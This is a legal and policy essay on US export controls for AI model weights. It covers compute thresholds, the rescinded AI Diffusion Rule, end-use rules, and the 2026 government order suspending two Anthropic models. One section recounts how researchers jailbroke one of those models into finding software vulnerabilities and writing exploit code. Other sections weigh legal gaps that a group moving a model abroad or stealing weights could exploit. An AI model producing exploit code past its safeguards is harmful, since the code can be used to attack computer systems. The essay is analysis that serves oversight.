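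Suppose a developer's best model took 10^27 operations to train, and its leaders want to move abroad lawfully with a model that needs no license. The largest model they could take would have used a tenth as much training compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model below the threshold could match the one they left behind in about two years. Distillation and extra computing at run time would shorten that delay by an amount that depends on the task.

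For many purposes, a model a year or two behind the best would be enough. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. In January 2025, BIS acknowledged that models trained with less than 10^26 operations had already "shown concerning capabilities". An older model is less useful for breaking into well-defended computer systems, because the defenders have newer ones. A group that hoped to overpower a government would probably want the best model available, which the threshold was most likely to catch.

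Insiders who had decided to steal a model would have little reason to make a compact version first, so they would copy the best one. Staying below the compute threshold is mainly useful to leaders who want to stay within the law and have months to prepare.

### Counting compute or testing capability

The main argument for compute thresholds is practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three strengths: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the companies that run the data centers may be able to check it. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they would know early whether they needed a license. A company planning to move abroad would also find it hard to hide a month of training on 100,000 rented chips from the chips' owner.

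A high threshold also spares most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so only they would bear the burden. This advantage fades if the threshold stays fixed. Epoch AI concluded from its forecast that regulators would have to keep raising the threshold or handle many more models.

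Raising the threshold has a drawback, because better methods let developers reach any given level of ability with less compute. BIS had two reasons for the control, and no single threshold can serve both for long. It wanted to control the most advanced models of the day, which requires a rising threshold. It also believed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make serious attacks much easier, and controlling that level of ability requires a falling one.

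BIS based its choice on evidence that more compute gives better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers also change the architecture, the data and the way they run the model. The California report adds that training compute is a poor predictor of how widely people will use a model, and that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of it.

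The alternative is to test what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do this in their safety frameworks, which require stronger security once a model reaches a defined level of capability. Regulators have mostly used compute instead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available, and its exemption for models weaker than the best open model already relied partly on benchmarks.

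A capability test could catch a small distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But testers cannot run it until the model exists, and the result depends on which tasks they choose, how hard they try and how much computing power they allow. If the developer runs the tests, leaders who want to take the model abroad have a reason to make it look weak. Government testers would not have that incentive, but they would need access to the model before it left the country.

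The California report suggests using compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter to find "entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". BIS applied its threshold to each model separately. An export rule based on the report's suggestion could use compute to identify a company, then require tests of every closed model it wanted to send abroad, including small ones.

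## The rescission, and what law still applies to model weights

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), explained that a formal rescission and a replacement rule would follow, and the older chip controls stayed in force in the meantime.

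The instruction not to enforce the rule did not repeal it, so ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, remained in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) noted that BIS had not said whether it would abandon the control or bring it back in another form. On April 7, 2026, the text that BIS published online still included the rule that brought foreign-trained weights under American law. A developer that copied a controlled model to an ordinary server in France that spring would have broken the regulations as written, and its only protection would have been a non-enforcement policy that officials could reverse.

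BIS ended 18 months of uncertainty with a November 2026 rule that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said "has never been enforced". The new rule removed the worldwide license requirement and the entry for weights, and BIS did not replace the control on weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new restrictions also concern chips and the computing power they supply.

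### The case for and against the rule

The Commerce Department objected to the rule's "burdensome" requirements on companies, as the research firm Kharon reported at the time, and to its placing friendly countries in a second tier. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), by a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, lists Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union among the countries outside the top tier and says the rule gave them no clear way to move up.

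Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and companies with data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India lobbied against it. Critics argued that foreign competitors would take the customers American firms had to turn away, and would eventually catch up with those firms. The announcement of the rescission coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, where the two countries agreed to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

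Nearly all of this was about selling chips. The control on weights burdened the industry much less, because developers of closed models rarely give customers their weights, and the rule let American companies store weights at their own secure sites abroad. The administration's stated reasons for the rescission apply only weakly to weights, and it could have dropped the chip quotas while keeping the weights control.

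According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Biden administration wanted the rule to keep the most advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted security conditions. In a companion rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS argued that frontier models could help people design weapons of mass destruction and make military planning faster and more accurate.

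The Sheppard Mullin article argued more narrowly that the rule still worked and should have been kept until a replacement was ready. Without 4E091 and red flag 28, a cloud company could use lawfully acquired chips to train a very large model for a Chinese customer, with no risk of helping an unlicensed export of the weights. BIS responded in November 2026 by restricting chips for data centers that supply a lot of computing power to such customers. That made it harder for Chinese companies to train models abroad, but there was still no separate control on finished weights.

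### What it means for weights to have no entry

A model built for controlled work, such as missile guidance, might still fall under another entry. But a general-purpose model now appears to be EAR99, which means it needs a license only if a rule about its destination, recipient or use requires one. If no such rule applied, a developer could sell the weights of its best closed model to an ordinary civilian company in China without a BIS license.

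The change also affects insiders. Someone who uploads stolen weights to an accomplice in London still commits theft, but probably doesn't violate export controls. The upload would also have been an export violation under the January 2025 rule, had BIS enforced it.

A developer might argue that the EAR no longer cover weights at all. Information is subject to the rules only if it meets the definition of "technology", and BIS had settled that weights do by listing them as technology. Without that entry, BIS would have to show that a file of numbers is technology or software. It would have a good argument, since nobody can run the model without the file, but the definitions do not mention weights.

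### Destinations and recipients

BIS and the Treasury Department together administer broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A developer has to get permission to send model weights to any of these countries, whatever it knows about how the weights will be used.

The Entity List names foreign companies, organizations and people that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. BIS sets the license requirement for each entry, and many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The exporter has to find out who is involved in the transaction, but the license requirement applies regardless of what the listed party plans to do with the weights.

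In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change two months later. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, the list does not automatically cover a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company.

BIS could use the Entity List against a group that moved abroad. Congress authorized a list of foreign persons, so BIS should not be able to list an American developer, but it could list an Emirati company that the developer's owners had set up to receive the model. Further deliveries of weights, chips or software to that company would then need a license, but the listing would not remove any weights it already had.

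### Forbidden uses

Several other rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and exporters cannot escape the rules by ignoring evidence.

For China, Burma, Cambodia and some other countries, the military end-use rule, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (§ 744.21), applies only to items that a supplement lists by ECCN. Weights no longer have an ECCN, so the rule alone would not stop a developer from sending them to a Chinese company, even if the developer knew the company would use them for army logistics. The rule is stricter for Russia. In *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), BIS extended it to everything subject to the EAR except some food and medicine. BakerHostetler's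 *Current State of BIS Export Controls* (2023) adds that the rule also applies to Russian military users outside Russia.

The military-intelligence rule (§ 744.22) does cover unlisted weights. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a developer to get a license for any item it knows is at least partly for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or the embargoed countries. Similar rules cover any item that the exporter knows will help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

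BIS also restricts what US persons, including American citizens living abroad, may do themselves. Section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR), requires a license for "support", which includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of these uses:

- nuclear explosives, outside a list of exempt countries
- missiles in Country Group D:4, which includes the Gulf states, or in Cuba
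- chemical or biological weapons anywhere
- military intelligence in the countries covered by § 744.22.

Support can involve items that are not subject to the EAR. An American researcher in Abu Dhabi who knowingly adapted a foreign-made model for an Emirati missile program would need a license, even if neither the model nor the computers had any connection with the United States. BIS can also tell a specific person that an activity needs a license. It may do so orally if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days.

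Of these restrictions, only the one on chemical and biological weapons applies in every country, so it is the most likely to cover a private group in a friendly country. None of the end-use rules mentions seizing power or escaping domestic regulation. A group with a forbidden purpose would presumably hide it, and BIS would need evidence of it to show that the transfer had required a license.

### The May 2025 policy statement

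On the day of the rescission, BIS explained how it might apply the end-use rules to companies that help train AI models. *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers training for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. It warns that a license may be needed to send chips to a data center that will do the training, or to change the user or use of chips already abroad for that purpose. Americans who help with the training may also need a license.

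The statement does not make entirely clear what the exporter has to know. Its opening says that the rules apply when there is knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but its descriptions of the activities mention only knowledge of training for a company from one of the named countries. Morrison Foerster reads this to mean that training for such a company is a red flag the exporter has to investigate, while the license requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the model's eventual use. The statement is guidance, so it cannot create a requirement that the regulations lack.

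The result is somewhat lopsided. An American engineer who helps a Chinese company train a model may need a license, but the statement does not mention a developer that sells the company a finished model. It also does not cover an American developer that trains models for itself in the Gulf.

### Encrypted copies and keys

Remote use of software on an American server has traditionally fallen outside export controls only if the foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code, license key or controlled technology, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

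The exception for end-to-end encrypted files, § 734.18(a)(5), also has conditions. BIS requires the file to stay encrypted from the sender's own secure system to the recipient's, with encryption that meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or is at least as effective. Data that pass through a D:5 country over the internet do not count as stored there. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a developer could encrypt its weights in Oregon, keep the key there and store the file with a cloud company in Dubai without exporting anything. If the cloud company also had the key, the exception would not apply.

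An encrypted model can't be run, because a chip needs the decrypted numbers. Under sections 734.15 and 734.19, decrypting the file, or knowingly giving someone else the key to do so, needs authorization wherever sending the file unencrypted would. The developer may therefore still need a license before anyone opens the file.

Sending model weights to most friendly countries does not require authorization today, whether or not the weights are encrypted. Encryption would matter if BIS restored a control on weights. A company with an encrypted copy in Dubai might then need authorization to open it. A company that had already sent an unencrypted copy would have completed its export, and could arguably keep running the model on the same servers without making a new one. BIS might still try to regulate copies already abroad. In November 2026 it told data centers already supplying large amounts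 of computing power to Chinese companies to obtain licenses within 90 days.

Section 734.19 also covers software license keys, which activate a product or renew the right to use it. BIS controls them in the same way as the product. If it adds a foreign company to the Entity List, a renewal key for that company may need a BIS license even though the original sale did not. A relocated group whose cluster ran on American software with annual licenses could therefore have trouble renewing them after its chips and weights had arrived.

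### A company's own servers in a friendly country

Today, a US company can copy its own closed weights to its own servers in Germany or the United Arab Emirates without a license from BIS, if no listed party is involved and the company knows of no forbidden use. The transfer is still an export, but neither the item nor the destination triggers a license requirement. The company's local staff can handle the weights, and the site does not have to meet the security standards that the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed. The company may need a license for the chips, but it would need one for the weights only if the government had imposed that requirement in a letter to the company, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

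## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign person, anywhere, received its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone within hours, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that certain exports now need a license. Rozenshtein described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. A similar letter could stop a developer from copying its weights to a friendly country, even though the published rules would allow the transfer.

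### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

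The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions that now needed a license:

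- sending or taking the models out of the United States
- sending them from one foreign country to another
- transferring them within a foreign country
- releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's online system, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

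Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

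### The dispute over the jailbreak

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had reluctantly imposed the export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

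Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same task to other models, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

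Reports about the launch also conflict. Axios, as quoted by 9to5Mac, reported that the administration had tried and failed to prevent the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's. If much weaker models could do the same work, the reported technique gave attackers little new. A worse jailbreak is still possible, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first and did not explain its concern publicly, so outsiders could not judge whether officials knew of anything more serious.

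### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a license to certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. On paper, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could now work without a license on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, the more heavily guarded version of the same model.

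Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lutnick told the company in a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that it no longer needed a license for either model. Fable 5 returned the next day.

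Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say what standard the model had to meet. The letter had given the government a strong bargaining position because Anthropic's best products remained unavailable during the negotiations.

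### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the letters usually require a license for sales to particular customers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. BIS does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with public restrictions.

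The June 12 letter cited two sources of authority. One was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of the military-intelligence rule, which works as follows:

1. The item has to be subject to the EAR.
2. BIS has to find an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, military intelligence in one of the countries that the rule names.
3. BIS informs the exporter, who then needs a license for the exports described in the notice.

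The existing regulation already lets BIS notify individual companies, so BIS does not have to write a new one. Once a developer receives the letter, it needs a license whatever it knows or believes about its customers.

Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, which was a difficulty for the Commerce Department because the letter covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. The department could argue that a model sent to Canada might be passed on to Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk, but knew of no precedent for using § 744.22 to require a license worldwide.

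The other authority, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), does not have this geographical problem. This part of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but officials may have to complete other steps before using it. Four House members, two from each party, raised this with Lutnick in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they said § 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. If they are right, § 4817(b)(1) is a poor basis for an order that takes effect the same evening.

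### Whether using a model is an export

Anthropic's foreign customers sent requests to its servers and received answers. That is an export only if something the regulations control reached the customer, which could be the model's weights, a particular answer, or access to the running model. The letter required a license for the two models by name, so it did not specify which of these was controlled.

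The weights fit the regulations best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says access to them is probably a release of technology. A control on weights alone would not have affected customers, but it would have affected Anthropic employees who worked with the weights and were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Unlike the January 2025 rule, the June 12 letter did not exempt permanent staff. Rozenshtein warned that the letter could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the vulnerability, and that such restrictions, if lasting, would make it very hard for American developers to hire from abroad.

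Even for weights, the Commerce Department needed to explain how the EAR applied. Technology under the EAR has to be for the development, production or use of some item, and Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not identify one. The department could have cited ECCN 4E091, but it was not enforcing that entry.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was outside the EAR because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this defense is plausible. But it seems stronger for an open-weight model, because users could not download Fable 5 or pass it on.

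A particular answer can be controlled even if the model is not. Suppose a user in Brazil gets Fable 5 to explain how to build a tool for breaking into industrial control systems. If the regulations cover such tools, the explanation could be "information necessary" to develop them, which would make it technology under Rozenshtein's reading. Anthropic would then have exported it by sending it to Brazil, even though the weights stayed in the United States.

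But most answers, such as a contract summary for a foreign lawyer, have nothing to do with controlled items. The output theory therefore supports an order to filter out dangerous answers. Rozenshtein concluded that it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not mention outputs or specify which controlled items they might help someone build. It also questions whether an answer the model has not yet written can count as a release.

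To cut off every foreign customer, the Commerce Department had to treat access to the running model as an export. BIS had taken nearly the opposite position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

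The best argument on the other side may be based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of systematically collecting its models' answers for this purpose. Commerce could argue that such access gives away much of what makes the model valuable, even if the weights stay where they are.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares the problem to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rules cover source code but not object code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty. The essay concludes that access to a model should not count as a release merely because distillation is possible.

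The comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States. Sending object code to Toronto is an export, although a Fable 5 user in Toronto does not receive the model's object code either. Distillation may also be more practical than the comparison implies, since companies have apparently done it on a large scale, but it does not give anyone the original model's weights. The argument that ordinary use is not an export looks stronger under the regulations as written.

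The essay also considers whether the government could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so they do not require proof that technology was transferred. But the underlying statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

If remote use is not an export, a group whose leaders move to Dubai and direct a model that stays in Oregon does not need a license that BIS could refuse. If remote use is an export, BIS could cut off the leaders' access by letter.

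### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A court nearly had to decide the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its products ran on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek a temporary block.

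TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported Legion's argument that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had given the Commerce Department. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped the suit when Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

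The way the case ended makes such letters hard to challenge. A letter can do most of its damage in a few weeks, and the government can withdraw it before a judge rules. The next developer to receive one will have little more legal guidance than Anthropic had.

### Using a letter to stop a relocation

If BIS learned that an American developer planned to copy its best model to its own servers in Abu Dhabi, BIS could send the developer a letter the same day requiring a license. The government's case would be easier than it was against Anthropic's remote users because the weights themselves would be leaving the country.

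BIS would still have to find a risk of diversion to a listed country's military intelligence, or rely on § 4817. The developer could reply that its own staff would guard the servers and that nobody in China or Russia would have access. But in June officials took a very broad view of that risk, and no court has rejected that view. A developer with valuable business in the United States would probably stop the transfer before arguing its case.

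All of this depends on BIS hearing about the plan in time. The Commerce Department acted three days after a public launch, when another company's researchers had already tested the model. Few outsiders could raise the alarm about an unreleased model, and customers would not notice a copy moving between a company's own servers. If the file left before the letter arrived, BIS could require a license to send it on to another country or user, but could not get it back.

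The government also relied on Anthropic to carry out the June letter. Anthropic itself turned off the servers, which produced the effect Rozenshtein calls a "global kill switch". It complied because it had staff, property and customers in the United States and was preparing to sell shares there. Leaders who had already moved their people and money abroad would have less to lose by ignoring a letter. A letter to a company also would not slow down insiders who were secretly copying its weights.

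If BIS did not trust the developer, it could write to the companies that store and run the developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their cloud services. They have large American businesses to protect, and they could refuse to send the weights abroad even if the developer wanted them to. This would not work for a developer that kept its only copies on its own machines.

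A letter could also make a foreign site hard to staff. In June Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models, and the second letter restored their access to Mythos 5 two weeks later. If BIS imposed similar terms on servers in Abu Dhabi, local engineers might need licenses to work with the weights. The terms would hardly affect a small group of Americans working in the United States, because the June letter did not restrict what American citizens and permanent residents at Anthropic could do with the models inside the country.

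The letter named two models, and Anthropic kept selling the others. A developer that received a similar letter might fine-tune the named model, rename it and claim that the letter did not apply. BIS could prevent this with broader wording. It could also send a second letter, but only after finding out that the new version existed.

### Favoritism and the case for discretion

The June letter gave other developers no standard for judging whether their models might be next. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, and that some observers suspected a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein pointed to reports that the government did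 not plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling was about the export order, but the California ruling makes the suspicion of favoritism harder to dismiss, and the Washington ruling suggests that some judges will defer to officials on national security.

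Defenders of the letter can answer that the government needs discretion to act quickly. A public rulemaking would give a developer months to upload its weights before the rule took effect. Officials may also have good reason to keep their evidence secret, since publishing details of a jailbreak would help attackers use it. These are strong reasons to let the government act first and explain afterwards, but they do less to justify an order with no end date and no published test for lifting it.

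Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could, without new legislation, identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on any model that has them. Congress could also keep emergency letters but let each one expire after a few weeks unless officials justified it to a judge.

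Officials can also use their discretion to do nothing. If a developer's leaders had friends in the administration, BIS might never send them a letter, and no rule would oblige it to. A published license requirement would at least force the developer to apply, which would leave a record of who approved the move.

The government has also restricted a model without sending a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and that OpenAI agreed. No second "is informed" letter to a model developer appears to have become public since July 2026. BIS keeps these letters confidential, so one could exist without outsiders knowing, particularly if it concerned a model the public had never used.

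## Publishing weights, free speech and the encryption controls of the 1990s

A developer can exempt its model from the export rules by publishing the weights. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a national laboratory at Stanford. People in Dubai or Beijing can then download the model without anyone needing a BIS license.

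Sharing weights with a few chosen people does not count as publication. A developer that gave its model to ten foreign partners on condition that they keep it to themselves would still be exporting an unpublished item. But weights that a thief posts online probably do count as published, because the test is whether the public can get them.

It is less clear whether the upload itself can require a license. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) put technology "made public by the transaction in question" outside the rules. If BIS still takes that view, a developer that received a letter like the one Anthropic got in June 2026 could publish the model, and the letter would no longer apply to it. BIS would presumably reply that the developer needed a license before posting it.

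The exclusion has two exceptions. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* notes the one for certain encryption software, and the other is for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun. Neither covers model weights, but they show that BIS can keep control of a kind of file after someone has put it online.

### Why a group would rather keep its weights secret

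A group that publishes its model gives it to everyone, including rival companies, foreign intelligence services and the government it is trying to escape. It also can't withdraw the model later, because published weights "are shared globally in minutes", as the reporter Tony Peng puts it in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Publication is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants to be the only one with a powerful model.

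The group might still have an advantage, but it would come from its chips rather than from the model. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open weights are useful to anyone "with access to the needed computing power". A group with 100,000 chips could run thousands of copies of a model while a university ran two or three.

Publication makes more sense for insiders who want to keep anyone from monopolizing a model. An employee who feared that the company's leaders or the government would do so might leak the weights. The leak would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give the model to criminals and terrorists.

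A relocating group may get more use out of models that others have published. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, are Chinese. He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The group could leave its own weights behind, download an open model in Abu Dhabi and be less than a year behind in that field. The estimate does not cover other abilities, and the lag may be longer for some of them, but it suggests that stolen weights would lose much of their exclusive value within months unless the thieves could also train a successor.

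### Where export controls can still act

In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But a year later, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the US and Chinese governments had both signaled that they planned to rein in these models.

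Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Hardware is the most obvious candidate, since a downloaded model cannot run without chips.

The government can also put pressure on the companies that develop or host a model. An article in Lawfare describes two measures that the Trump administration was reportedly considering in September 2026. One was to add Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, to the Entity List. The other was an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The first would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology for its next model, and the second would make Kimi K3 less convenient to use in the United States, but neither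 would remove a copy of it from a server in the Gulf.

Officials have the most control before publication, when only the developer has the file. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against using export controls even then. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and foreign users could still get copies through theft or intermediaries. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends instead that developers assess each model's risks under independent oversight and release the most dangerous models only to vetted researchers. That approach would be better suited to a private group moving AI abroad, because it depends on what the model can do rather than on which foreigners might receive it.

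### Encryption as a munition

The United States has tried before to keep software from leaving the country. Until 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption under the same rules as weapons. American companies could usually export mass-market products only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

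In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

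Officials treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk of source code printed in it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

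Two academics challenged the rules in court. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes one of them, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the case ended without a new opinion.

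The other academic was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. So neither case left a binding ruling that the government could not require licenses for encryption exports.

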